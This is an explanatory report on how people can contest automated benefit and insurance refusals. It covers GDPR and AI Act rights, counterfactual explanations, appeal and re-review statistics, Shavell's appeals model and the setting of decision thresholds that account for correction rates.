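### Rights in Europe and Britain

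European law deals more directly with automated decisions. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018, and the EU's AI Act is taking effect in stages. Britain rewrote its version of the GDPR rules in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025.

| Provision | Decisions it covers | What the person gets | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Where the decision rests on a contract or consent: human intervention, a chance to give their view, and a right to contest | Applies |
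| AI Act, Article 26(11) | Decisions about people that a listed high-risk system makes or helps to make | Notice that the organisation is using the system | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on a listed high-risk system that seriously affect a person | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Applies in principle since 2 August 2026, with uncertain effect |
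| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision, a chance to respond, human intervention, and a right to contest | Applies since February 2026 |

Article 22 of the GDPR usually gives people claiming benefits no express right to contest a solely automated decision. It generally prohibits such decisions when they are this important, but makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. The express right to contest, in Article 22(3), applies only to the first two exceptions, and a benefits agency will usually rely on the third. The authorising law must then contain suitable safeguards of its own, so the claimant's position depends on national legislation.

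The word "solely" also excludes many systems in which an official makes the final decision. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this exclusion in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, which held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. In *Dun & Bradstreet*, in February 2025, the same court ruled that the company had to explain intelligibly how it had actually used the person's data, and that a formula alone was not enough.

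The EU is revising the GDPR. Member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reported the next day, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, that they still had to negotiate with the other EU institutions, so the existing Article 22 remains the law.

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* shows that the Act's right to an explanation applies when an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk AI system's output, even if the decision is not fully automated. The Act's list of high-risk systems includes those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. It excludes systems that only verify that someone is who they claim to be, so a failed fingerprint check at a welfare office would fall outside Article 86.

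It is unclear whether a claimant can use Article 86 yet. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* gives 2 August 2026 as the Act's general starting date. But amendments published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, postpone much of the Act's third chapter until 2 December 2027 for the listed systems, including the rule that classifies them as high-risk. A lawyer could argue that Article 86 already applies, because the amendments don't postpone it, or that it applies to nothing until the classification takes effect. Systems already in use when the chapter takes effect get further leeway, and public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make theirs comply.

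The British law now permits most solely automated decisions, subject to safeguards, instead of generally banning them. It keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, including biometric data that identifies a person. Unlike those in Article 22(3), its safeguards cover decisions by public authorities acting under statute, and they include telling the person about the decision. The safeguards do not apply if a human is meaningfully involved, as DWP's staff probably are when they review flagged requests for advances.

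None of these laws specifies what would prove a decision wrong. The *Dun & Bradstreet* court suggested that an organisation might meet its duty by describing how different personal data would have changed the result. Computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation, and it may be of limited help to someone who thinks the decision was wrong.

### Why an explanation seldom proves a mistake

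Suppose the agency tells Daniel that it would have approved him if his recorded monthly income had been $5 lower. He can't conclude from this that the refusal was wrong. It seems that two people whose incomes differ by $5 should get the same answer, but if so, the mistake could be in the hypothetical approval.

Freiesleben and colleagues prove that when an explanation conflicts with a sound intuition, the model must err somewhere near the person's case, but not necessarily in the case itself. Since most models err somewhere, an agency can accept this criticism and still keep its decision.

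The same limit applies to two other popular methods. LIME approximates the model around one case with a simple weighted sum, to show whether each feature raises or lowers the score. Suppose the approximation is close enough and shows that paying more rent made Daniel look less needy. Some probability estimate near his case would then be wrong, but the error might be too small to change anybody's result. Anchors finds a set of conditions under which the model nearly always gives the same answer. For example, it might find that the model refuses nearly everyone with a deposit above $200. Daniel may believe that having no job should be enough for approval. If he is right, and enough similar applicants have no job and a deposit above $200, the model gets some of them wrong, though Daniel may not be one of them.

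These proofs assume that the person's intuition is correct, and in benefits law it often isn't. Many benefits have a strict income limit, so the law may require an agency to pay one person and refuse another who earns slightly more.

Huang and Grote also doubt that counterfactuals make decisions easy to contest, but they give counterfactuals a larger role. They separate the evidence needed to start a review from the evidence needed to overturn a decision, and define contestability by the lower standard, that of starting a review. The $5 example might justify reviewing Daniel's file even though it could not overturn the decision. Much of the apparent disagreement between the two papers comes from this difference in standard.

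Discrimination is the clearest case in which a counterfactual can do more. If changing only an applicant's race would have changed the decision, the applicant has a serious complaint, however accurate the model is. Freiesleben and colleagues set such ethical objections aside. But finding the right counterfactual can take a lot of work. Huang and Grote describe a model that would still reject a candidate if only their race or only their sex were changed, but would accept them if both were changed. With five forbidden features, there are 31 combinations to check. An organisation that chooses which explanations to provide can also leave out the embarrassing ones.

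Counterfactuals are an indirect way to find a clerical error. In Huang and Grote's example, a bank rejects Aisha's mortgage application because it has recorded her debts incorrectly. A counterfactual would expose the mistake only if it included her debt-to-income ratio. The bank would do better to show her the record and ask whether it is correct.

### Three kinds of evidence in one claim

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can, by the organisation's own standards, justify reversing its decision. Daniel's claim, which the agency scored at 0.7 against a threshold of 0.8, shows what each kind would require.

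**Conflicting predictions.** Training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start the process. Suppose the agency trained 100 versions by the same method, all about equally accurate, and 40 would approve Daniel while 60 would refuse him. A version chosen at random has a 60% chance of being wrong if approval is the right answer given his features, and a 40% chance if refusal is. In general, the chance of error is at least as large as the smaller of the two shares.

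That is a strong reason to have a person look at the case, but a weak one to approve it automatically. The 40% applies to a version drawn at random, before anyone knows its answer. It is not the probability that this refusal was wrong, and most of the versions would refuse too. The result also assumes that the file is accurate. In Daniel's case, all 100 versions might treat the loan as income and refuse him, and comparing them would not reveal the mistake.

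**Wrong data about the person.** This evidence fits Daniel's actual problem. He would need to see what the agency had recorded, show with a bank statement and a letter that the deposit was a loan, and have the agency run the model again without the deposit. If the new score were 0.9, the agency could hardly defend the refusal, because it would have to reject the model it relies on. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend letting people try a limited number of corrected inputs themselves, so they can find out whether an error matters before they collect documents to prove it.

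**Overlooked evidence that overrules the prediction.** Suppose instead that the file was accurate, but Daniel lost his job last week and the model has no field for recent dismissals. The score of 0.7 may be sound for people with his recorded features, but his employer's letter could still show that he qualifies. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, with ideal models, using additional evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. In practice, the agency has no model that includes the letter, so Daniel must persuade an official that it outweighs the score.

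The threshold determines how many people are in this last position. Eligible applicants who score 0.7 on an accurate file have no error to point to, so if the threshold is 0.8, they will usually have to bring new evidence. If it were 0.6, the agency would have approved them without it. A stricter threshold therefore shifts the work of proving eligibility onto applicants, which is easier for those with a caseworker.

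The three kinds of evidence also require different things from the person. Only the agency can compare 100 versions of its model, but it can do so for everyone it refuses, including people who never appeal. Daniel's bank statement would settle his case much more firmly, but it helps only if he knows he needs it. Someone whose fingerprint is refused usually needs overruling evidence.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR arguably already entitles people to all of this. The case is strongest for personal data, because separate GDPR rights let people see their records and have errors corrected, whether or not a machine made the decision. The right to express a view gives some support for a right to submit new evidence. A right to learn how 100 alternative models would have decided is much harder to derive from the text. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that their proposals could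 be expensive and might expose trade secrets, but they reply that an organisation unable to support a genuine challenge should perhaps not automate the decision.

### Information and a way to use it

Information helps only people who can act on it. Huang and Grote propose letting people ask the model several questions they choose, within a limit that prevents them from reconstructing the model or extracting private data. They recognise that a layperson may not know which questions to ask, so they suggest providing caseworkers. Without that help, the scheme would favour people like Ruth, who already has a caseworker. Huang and Grote also warn that people who are already advantaged could use what they learn to manipulate later decisions.

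Other researchers define contestability to include the whole procedure. Kars Alfrink and colleagues (2023) define it as people's ability to obtain human intervention as part of a continuing relationship with those who control the system. Marco Almada's "contestability by design", as summarised by Lyons and colleagues, would have representatives of the affected groups help design the system, so that fewer decisions need contesting, and would provide a way to challenge each decision.

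Lyons and colleagues analysed 65 submissions to an Australian government consultation on AI ethics, which had proposed contestability as a principle. The companies, academics and public bodies disagreed about what contestability meant, but agreed that it should protect individuals. They also thought that automated decisions needed the same appeal processes as human ones. The sample contained few people from the groups that automated decisions affect most.

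The narrow definition is better for working out what information an agency should disclose, while the broader ones are better for estimating a correction rate, which depends on all six steps. As a quick check of any rule on government AI, Gaikwad and colleagues suggest asking who is affected, what harm the government tracks, where a person can complain, and who has the authority to correct the harm. Many rules cover only the first two questions.

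Individual challenges also tend to leave the underlying fault in place. Ruth's appeal corrects her file, but the software still counts loans as income. Lyons and colleagues suggest auditing for such systemic problems, much as an ombudsman investigates a government department. If the agency responded to Ruth's appeal by searching for other refusals that depended on a single deposit, it would find Daniel's, and he would get his grant without appealing.

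## Estimating how many wrong refusals are corrected, and for whom

Daniel never appealed, so the agency's appeal records don't show that it made a mistake in his case. The records give a fair count of the wrong refusals the agency reversed, but they leave out those that nobody challenged. The agency therefore can't calculate its correction rate *r* from these records alone, because it doesn't know the denominator, which is the total number of wrong refusals.

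The agency also has to decide which reversals to count. It might count any made within a year of the refusal, including those made without an appeal because staff noticed their own mistake. Second applications are harder to classify. Someone who reapplies and succeeds may have had the original mistake corrected, or may have lost a job in the meantime and now qualify for the first time.

### What appeal statistics leave out

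American health insurers publish unusually detailed figures on refusals, which they call denials. In Medicare Advantage, private insurers cover people who qualify for Medicare, the public programme for older and disabled people. These insurers often require doctors to get approval before treating a patient (prior authorisation). According to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy organisation KFF, insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of these denials, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those appealed. Multiplying the two percentages shows that appeals fully or partly reversed about 9.3% of all denials.

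Estimating the correction rate, *r*, requires finding out how many of the unappealed denials were wrong. The 80.7% figure is not *r* because it covers only people who appealed, and 9.3% would equal *r* only if every denial had been wrong.

Take 10,000 denials at the 2024 rates. Patients and doctors appeal 1,150 of them, insurers reverse 928, and 8,850 go unappealed. If *u* is the share of unappealed denials that were wrong, then

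*r* = 928 / (928 + 8,850 × *u*).

| Unappealed denials that were wrong (*u*) | Wrong denials nobody appealed | All wrong denials | Correction rate (*r*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 443 | 1,371 | 68% |
| 20% | 1,770 | 2,698 | 34% |
| 50% | 4,425 | 5,353 | 17% |

The same appeal statistics could therefore come from a system that corrects two-thirds of its mistakes or from one that corrects a sixth of them.

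The calculation assumes that every reversal corrected a true error and that every failed appeal was rightly rejected. KFF points out that some appeals may have succeeded only because the first request lacked the necessary documents. If the patient qualified all along, the refusal was still wrong, even though the insurer couldn't have known. But reviewers can also approve patients who don't qualify. If they did so in a quarter of the 928 reversals, *r* in the middle row would be 28% instead of 34%. It would be lower still if some of the failed appeals were wrongly rejected.

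More insurers had to publish figures for 2025, but these are less useful for this purpose. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) covers the largest insurers in three markets. They reversed 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in privately managed Medicaid (the public programme for people on low incomes) and 43% in the federal marketplace for individual insurance. The rules require only percentages, so readers can't calculate what share of all denials the insurers reversed. An insurer that reports 0% may have rejected every appeal or received none.

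The 2025 figure for Medicare Advantage leaves out smaller insurers and urgent requests, so the fall from 80.7% to 67% may not be a trend. Differences between the markets partly reflect how appeals work. When a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, which doesn't happen in the other two markets. Federal inspectors have suggested that this automatic review encourages Medicare Advantage insurers to examine appeals more closely.

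### Who contests, and who wins

Insurers also deny claims for payment after treatment. Michal Horný, Olivia Yu and Alex Hoagland (2025) examined 51,299 such denials issued by private insurers to US adults between 2017 and 2019. According to UMass Amherst's *Low-income Patients Experience Greatest Financial Burden From Health Insurance Claim Denials*, patients with household incomes below $50,000, or their doctors, contested fewer denials than better-off patients did, and won less often when they contested. Education made no measurable difference to how often patients contested denials or won.

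The income gap in reversal rates was small. Health Exec's *Patients making under $50K are less likely to have claim denials reversed* reports reversal rates of 52% for households earning over $100,000 and 48% for those earning under $50,000, but doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all denials or only of contested ones. Poorer patients also have claims denied more often. An earlier study of preventive care, *Social Determinants of Health and Insurance Claim Denials for Preventive Care* (Hoagland, Yu and Horný, 2024), found that insurers denied 2.11% of claims from households earning under $30,000 and 1.02% from those earning at least $100,000.

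Patients from racial and ethnic minorities contested fewer denials than white patients but won more often when they did. The researchers suggest that minority patients may have faced greater obstacles to contesting, such as bias or clinics with few staff to resubmit claims, or that some may have contested only the denials that were plainly wrong. Both could be true, and in either case a high success rate would be weak evidence of how many mistakes went uncorrected.

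In an invented example, two groups each receive 1,000 denials, 300 of them wrong, and appeals always reach the right answer. The first group contests 400 denials, 200 of them wrong, so it wins 50% of its appeals and has a correction rate of 67% (200 of the 300 wrong denials). The second group contests 100 denials, 80 of them wrong, so it wins 80% of its appeals but has a correction rate of only 27%. An agency that compared only the success rates would wrongly conclude that its appeals served the second group better.

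The claims data don't show whether the patient or the doctor contested a denial. Horný had expected patients to contest most of them, but came to think that doctors' offices have good reason to do so, since collecting from one insurer is easier than collecting small amounts from many patients. Whether a patient's wrongful denial gets corrected may therefore depend on the clinic's billing staff.

Weinreb and Landon (2026), in *Variation in medical claim denials*, studied appeals by providers using 234 million claims from 2019. They counted any resubmission of a denied claim as an appeal, and calculated the overturn rate as the share of denials appealed multiplied by the share of appeals won. Doctors and other clinicians with the most low-income patients eventually recovered 46.2% of the value that insurers had first denied, compared with 51.3% for other clinicians. For inpatient hospital care,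 the figures were 64.0% and 70.7%. For outpatient care, however, hospitals serving the most low-income patients recovered more than other hospitals, 57.8% compared with 50.9%.

Weinreb and Landon suggest that providers with thin margins may be less able to pay people to prepare claims and pursue appeals. They also allow that these providers may submit more claims that deserve denial. Their data don't include the reasons for denials, so the lower overturn rates don't prove that these providers have a lower correction rate.

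### Shavell's model of appeals

An agency might assume that people who don't appeal mostly know they were rightly refused. In *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (1995), the legal economist Steven Shavell worked out when that assumption would be reasonable. He argued that appeals let a legal system use what losing parties know about its mistakes. Making every trial more careful costs money in every case, whereas an appeal court hears only some cases. If the people who appeal are mostly victims of error, the system corrects its mistakes cheaply.

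Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of Litigation and the Legal Process*, sets out the model in more detail. Let *g* be what a person gains from a reversal and *k* the total cost to them of appealing. Let *q*<sub>w</sub> be the chance that the reviewer reverses a wrong decision and *q*<sub>c</sub> the chance that the reviewer reverses a correct one. People appeal when the expected gain exceeds the cost, so only the victims of error will appeal if

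*q*<sub>c</sub> × *g* < *k* < *q*<sub>w</sub> × *g*.

In Shavell's example, a reversal is worth $100,000, and the court reverses 80% of wrong decisions and 30% of correct ones. An appeal is therefore worth $80,000 to someone with a good case and $30,000 to someone with a bad one. If appealing costs $50,000, only people with good cases appeal. If it costs $10,000, both groups appeal, and the state can deter those with bad cases by charging a $40,000 fee. If it costs $100,000, nobody appeals unless the state offers a subsidy, and a $50,000 subsidy is enough for people with good cases to appeal but not for those with bad ones.

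The model requires people to know when a decision is wrong, and reviewers to reverse wrong decisions more often than correct ones. Shavell acknowledges that litigants may not recognise an error. But even if everyone knew whether their decision was wrong, the model would fail when appealing is much harder for some people than for others.

Suppose the grant is worth $1,000 and the reviewers are as accurate as Shavell's court. An appeal is then worth $800 to someone the agency wrongly refused and $300 to someone it rightly refused. Appealing costs people in Ruth's position $100 in time and effort, so they appeal whether or not the refusal was right. It costs people in Daniel's position $900, so they never appeal. The agency could learn from its appeals who had a low cost of appealing, but not who had been wrongly refused.

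No single fee or subsidy would work for both groups. To deter people like Ruth from appealing correct refusals without also deterring them from appealing wrong ones, the agency would have to charge them between $200 and $700. To get people like Daniel to appeal only wrong refusals, it would have to pay them between $100 and $600. A single amount can work for both groups only if their costs differ by less than (*q*<sub>w</sub> − *q*<sub>c</sub>) × *g*, which is $500 here, but their costs differ by $800. The grant may matter more to Daniel than to Ruth, which would raise his *g*, but that doesn't help him if he can't afford the bus fare. The agency could do more by reducing his costs, for instance by taking appeals over the phone.

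In *On the Design of the Appeals Process*, Shavell (2010) recognises that some people who lose at trial can't afford to appeal. He proposes letting them ask for a cheap preliminary review, after which the court would decide whether to hear the full appeal. A benefits agency could similarly offer a quick check of the file before asking anyone for documents.

Shavell also concluded that a trial court should spend less on avoiding errors when appeals exist, because an error does less harm if someone can reverse it. This closely resembles the threshold proposal. In the 2003 example, an uncorrected error does $500,000 of harm. An appeal costs society $150,000 and succeeds four times out of five, which reduces the expected cost of an error to $250,000. But this assumes that every victim appeals. If only 30% did, the expected cost would be $425,000, and a court that planned on $250,000 would tolerate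 too many errors.

Edward Schwartz raised a different objection in *A Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”* (1995). If only victims of error appealed, a judge who realised this would reverse every decision. People with bad cases would then start appealing too, and an appeal would no longer be a sign of error. Shavell's answer was that rules of procedure should stop judges from treating the appeal itself as evidence, but Schwartz doubted that judges would have any reason to obey such rules. Shavell did not accept the criticism in his *Reply to a Comment on The Appeals Process* (1996). A benefits agency can at least train its reviewers to decide each case on the documents, so Schwartz's objection is probably a less serious problem for the agency than unequal costs are.

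### Random re-review

The agency can estimate the total number of wrong refusals by having experts examine a random sample of all refusals, including those nobody appealed. For *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), the US health department's Office of Inspector General reviewed a random sample of 250 prior-authorisation denials that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers had issued in the first week of June 2019. It estimated that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. In some of these cases the insurer had applied extra clinical criteria of its own, and in others it had said that the documents were insufficient when the file already contained enough.

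In 2019 patients and doctors appealed 7.5% of Medicare Advantage denials, and insurers reversed a little over 80% of those, or about 6% of all denials. Even if every reversal had corrected one of the 13% of denials that were wrong, appeals would have corrected just under half of the wrong denials. The true share was probably lower, since some people won by sending new documents. The 13% figure comes from a small sample and has a margin of about four points either side, so this rough ceiling could be anywhere from 35% to nearly 70%.

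Unemployment insurance provides a more regular example, and one closer to Ruth and Daniel's grant. The US Department of Labor has states re-examine random samples of the claims they deny. As O'Rourke (2025), in *Workers Denied*, explains, the samples include at least 150 cases a year in each state for each of three types of denial:

- monetary, when the worker earned too little in the qualifying period;
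- separation, when the reason for leaving the job rules out benefits;
- nonseparation, which covers other reasons, such as not looking for work.

Over the past ten years, between 9% and 19% of all denials were improper, meaning the worker was entitled to benefits. In 2023, 11% of monetary denials were improper nationally, but 26% were in California and 35% in Georgia.

The investigators interview people again and collect new information. In Georgia, 98% of the errors in monetary denials came from incorrect wage records. A reviewer who relied on the same records would have missed nearly all of them. However, the investigators consider only the state's original reason for the denial, so a worker who had earned enough might still be ineligible for another reason.

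The department also publishes an adjusted rate, which leaves out errors that the state had corrected before the investigation, either on appeal or by changing its own decision. An agency with both rates can estimate the share of errors already corrected:

*r* = 1 − (adjusted rate / unadjusted rate).

If 12% of denials were improper and 9% were still improper at the time of the investigation, the state had already corrected a quarter of its errors. An example report from the U.S. Department of Labor, for a placeholder state called ZZ, lists rates of 11.78% and 11.14% for nonseparation denials, which would mean that the state had corrected only about 5%. Some workers will win their appeals after the investigation, so to measure the eventual correction rate, an agency must check the same cases again later. States could do this with the samples of denials they already investigate. *Unemployment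 Insurance Program Letter No. 01-26* (U.S. Department of Labor, 2025) gives instructions for completing the 2025 samples.

How many cases to sample depends on how precise the answer needs to be. For an expected error rate *p* and a margin of error *e*, at the usual 95% confidence level, the number is

*n* = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *e*².

An agency needs about 384 cases to measure a rate of about 10% to within 3 points. A sample of 150 gives a margin of nearly 5 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. The agency also needs 384 cases in each group it wants to measure this precisely. The difference between two such groups then has a margin of about 4 points.

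A sample that size still leaves *r* quite uncertain. Suppose an insurer with the 10,000 denials in the earlier example re-examines 384 of the unappealed ones and finds 10% wrong. Its best estimate of *r* is 51%. But the true error rate among unappealed denials could reasonably be between 7% and 13%, so *r* could be between 45% and 60%.

The insurer should draw this sample after the deadline for appeals has passed, or some of the people in it may still appeal. It should also correct the mistakes it finds, but count those corrections separately so that the re-review doesn't raise the correction rate it was meant to measure.

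### Predicting correction for different cases

If correction rates vary, an agency may want to predict them when it makes a decision, using the type of case, the channel the case came through, or the applicant's personal traits.

**Type of case.** The agency already knows what the person applied for and why it refused. Traditional Medicare, the version the government runs directly, requires prior authorisation for only a few services. KFF gives separate 2022 figures for three groups of these services. The third column below is the product of the first two.

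| Service | Denials appealed | Appeals won | All denials reversed on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-emergency ambulance transport | 19.6% | 26.3% | 5.2% |
| Certain hospital outpatient services | 6.6% | 22.2% | 1.5% |
| Certain medical equipment and supplies | 1.5% | 63.9% | 1.0% |

Patients denied equipment won most of their appeals, but so few appealed that they had the smallest share of denials reversed. The last column isn't *r*, because these figures don't show how many of the denials were wrong. Re-reviewing denials of each type would provide that number.

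Agencies can also use case type to decide where to look for errors. Nationally, in 7% of monetary denials in the unemployment sample, the state had recalculated the worker's entitlement but had not applied an alternative earnings period. Over half of these denials were improper, and those errors made up more than a third of all improper monetary denials. O'Rourke suggests that states recalculate when the facts are unclear, as when an employer has underreported wages. The group may also include denials that the state had already corrected by recalculating. An agency could find more errors for the same effort by sampling such cases more heavily, but it would need to weight the results to match the full population.

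People who apply through a caseworker, a hospital or a website can have very different amounts of help if something goes wrong. Appeals reversed about 9% of Medicare Advantage's prior-authorisation denials in 2024, while providers in the 2019 data eventually got paid for about 60% of the value of the claims that Medicare Advantage insurers had first denied. The two figures come from different years and count different things, and billing errors are often easy to fix. But a hospital's billing department resubmits claims as part of its daily work, whereas a patient waiting for a scan needs someone to find time for an appeal.

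Appeal rates also differ between organisations. In 2024 patients and doctors appealed 1.6% of denials by the insurer Kaiser and 19.9% of those by CVS. Although 51% of appeals at Kaiser succeeded, they reversed less than 1% of all its denials. By comparing appeal rates across its offices, an agency might find one that gave out no appeal forms.

There is only weak evidence that income, age or language predicts a person's chance of having a wrong refusal corrected. In Horný and colleagues' data, education didn't matter, and the highest and lowest income groups differed by only four points, too small a gap for an agency to infer much about a particular applicant. Gaps may be wider for benefits, where no doctor's office is seeking payment.

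Using traits also requires much more data. Four income bands, three age groups and two languages make 24 combinations, and re-reviewing 384 refusals for each would mean 9,216 re-reviews. An agency could avoid some of this work by training a model on past appeals, but the model would learn only from people who had appealed, and Daniel isn't among them. The agency would do better to record whether an applicant had a working phone number or help from a caseworker, since these directly affect whether someone can appeal. It would still have to re-review refusals of applicants with and without a phone or caseworker to find out how much difference each made.

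## Computing a threshold that counts the chance of correction

An agency that has estimated *r* knows how often a wrong refusal becomes permanent. To turn that into a threshold, it also has to assign a weight to each kind of mistake. The arithmetic is short, but choosing the weights is harder, and a poor choice can matter as much as a poor estimate of *r*.

### From two costs to a threshold

Let *p* be the probability that an applicant is eligible, *A* the cost of a wrong approval and *C* the cost of a wrong refusal. If the agency approves, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *A*. If it refuses, the expected cost is *p* × *C*. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, derive Elkan's threshold by choosing whichever decision has the lower expected cost. The agency should approve when

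(1 − *p*) × *A* ≤ *p* × *C*,

which rearranges to

*p* ≥ *A* / (*A* + *C*).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a wrong refusal is twice as bad as a wrong approval, the threshold is 1/3. Only the ratio matters, because multiplying both harms by the same number leaves the decisions unchanged. An agency that dislikes putting dollar figures on hardship can therefore ask its managers how many wrong approvals they would accept to prevent one wrong refusal. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), which deals with kidneys from deceased donors, uses such a ratio. It gives one mistake a weight of 1 and the other a weight of β, so the threshold is 1/(1 + β). It tries seven values of β from 0.1 to 9, which give thresholds from 0.91 down to 0.10.

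The correction rate enters through *C*. Let *K* be the cost of a wrong refusal that the agency later corrects, and *L* the cost of one that it never corrects. On average, a wrong refusal then costs

*C* = *r* × *K* + (1 − *r*) × *L*.

Suppose Ruth and Daniel's grant is worth $3,000 a year, and the agency loses the full amount when it approves someone ineligible, so *A* is $3,000. A corrected refusal costs $600 in delay, travel and paperwork, including the agency's work on the appeal. An uncorrected refusal costs $6,000, twice the value of the grant, because the money matters more to a poor household than to the average taxpayer.

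If appeals correct 80% of wrong refusals, *C* is 0.8 × 600 + 0.2 × 6,000 = $1,680, and the threshold is 3,000/4,680, or 0.64. If they correct only 10%, *C* is $5,460 and the threshold is 0.35. Approving an applicant who has a 50% chance of being eligible has an expected cost of $1,500. Refusing them has an expected cost of $840 if appeals correct 80% of wrong refusals, so the agency should refuse. If appeals correct only 10%, the expected cost of refusing rises to $2,730, and the agency should approve.

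| Correction rate (*r*) | Cost of a wrong refusal (*C*) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $6,000 | 0.33 |
| 10% | $5,460 | 0.35 |
| 50% | $3,300 | 0.48 |
| 80% | $1,680 | 0.64 |
| 90% | $1,140 | 0.72 |
| 100% | $600 | 0.83 |

The threshold is more sensitive to *r* when *r* is high. Increasing *r* from 10% to 20% raises the threshold by about 2 points, while increasing it from 80% to 90% raises the threshold by 8. An agency with a good appeals system therefore needs a more precise estimate of *r* than one with a bad system.

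An existing threshold also implies a correction rate. The 80% threshold at Ruth and Daniel's agency makes sense at these costs only if a wrong refusal costs $750, which requires appeals to correct 97% of wrong refusals. Managers may be using such a threshold even though they would never claim that appeals correct so many errors.

Ruth and Daniel both scored 0.7. With correction rates of 90% for people in Ruth's position and 10% for people in Daniel's, the formula refuses Ruth and approves Daniel, which raises questions of fairness that the formula can't resolve. With a single rate of 50% for everyone, it approves both.

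An agency that wants a single threshold should average the costs and apply the formula to that average, rather than average the thresholds. Averaging the two groups' thresholds gives 0.54, while using their average cost gives 0.48. The gap is much larger in Probabl's *Cost-sensitive learning to optimize business metrics*, a tutorial on card fraud. It calculates a separate threshold for each payment, and these average 0.19, but a direct search for the most profitable single threshold gives 0.03.

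### Sending doubtful cases to a reviewer

Suppose that, besides approving or refusing, the agency can pay $150 for a human reviewer who always reaches the right answer. A review is worthwhile when it costs less than the expected cost of the mistake it might prevent. For an applicant the agency would otherwise refuse, that means *p* × *C* > 150, or *p* > 150/*C*. For one it would otherwise approve, it means (1 − *p*) × 3,000 > 150, or *p* < 0.95. Applicants between these two limits form the referral band and go to the reviewer.

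The band runs from 8.9% to 95% when *r* is 80%, and from 2.7% to 95% when *r* is 10%. The upper edge stays at 95% because it depends on the cost of a wrong approval, which the applicant's chances on appeal don't affect.

Ruth and Daniel are well inside the band at either correction rate, so both would get a review and, because they are eligible, the grant. If there are plenty of cheap, accurate reviewers, the threshold of 0.64 or 0.35 doesn't decide any case. The correction rate then matters only for people to whom the model gives a very low probability of qualifying. Reviews aren't worthwhile for anyone if they cost more than *A* × *C*/(*A* + *C*), which is $1,077 when *r* is 80% and $1,936 when it is 10%. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) derives a similar break-even price for a whole caseload.

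Few agencies could review so many people. In the invented group of 1,000 applicants, every score from 0.1 to 0.9 falls inside the band, so the agency would have to review all of them. In *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) prove that limited reviews should go to the cases with the largest expected saving, which is the expected cost of the best automatic decision minus the $150.

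| Score | Applicants | Saving per review, *r* = 80% | Saving per review, *r* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 400 | $150 | $150 |
| 0.7 | 200 | $750 | $750 |
| 0.5 | 100 | $690 | $1,350 |
| 0.3 | 100 | $354 | $1,488 |
| 0.1 | 200 | $18 | $396 |

With 200 reviews available, the agency should examine the people scored at 0.7 if appeals usually work, and those scored at 0.5 and 0.3 if they don't. It should not simply review the cases where the model is least certain, because scores of 0.7 and 0.3 are equally uncertain, yet at a correction rate of 10% reviewing the lower score saves twice as much.

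Ranking by expected saving also lets the agency act on differences between applicants in a milder way than setting different thresholds. If it knows which cases are unlikely to be corrected, it can move them up the reviewers' list while keeping one threshold for everyone. Nobody is then refused for being good at appeals, though someone like Daniel may get a review that would otherwise have gone to someone like Ruth.

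Real reviewers make mistakes, and according to Yu and colleagues, a review improves accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often than the model on the cases referred. They tested this with simulated reviewers on predictions of whether a river would be too warm for salmon. The model was right on about 93% of the days it referred. Reviewers who were right 90% of the time reduced overall accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%, while reviewers who were right 95% of the time raised it to 93.6%. Reviewers of doubtful benefit claims can be less accurate and still help, since approving everyone scored at 0.7 is right only 70% of the time.

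With 90% accurate reviewers, the agency's band shrinks to 25–89% when *r* is 80%, and to 9–79% when *r* is 10%. The upper edge now moves too, because reviewers will wrongly refuse some eligible people. Where those refusals are seldom corrected, approving anyone above 79% without a review is safer. These figures assume reviewers are equally accurate on every case, which is unlikely. An agency can measure their accuracy by having a second reviewer check a sample of their decisions.

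*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) points out that when review capacity is limited, the cost of a referral also depends on the state of the queue. A longer queue makes each referral more expensive. If the wait does $500 of harm to an eligible applicant, a referral costs $150 + $500 × *p*, and the upper edge falls from 95% to 81%, while the lower edge hardly changes. When the queue is long, the agency should therefore pay people who very likely qualify instead of referring them.

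### Mending the appeal route instead

Lowering the threshold compensates for a low correction rate without changing it. The alternative is to raise the rate, for example by taking appeals over the phone or helping people with documents.

Suppose the agency uses a threshold of 0.64 for its 1,000 applicants, but appeals correct only 10% of wrong refusals. It makes 100 wrong approvals and 100 wrong refusals, 90 of which are never corrected. The total cost is 100 × $3,000 for the wrong approvals plus 100 × $5,460 for the wrong refusals, or $846,000.

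| Policy | Wrong approvals | Wrong refusals | Never corrected | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.64, *r* = 10% | 100 | 100 | 90 | $846,000 |
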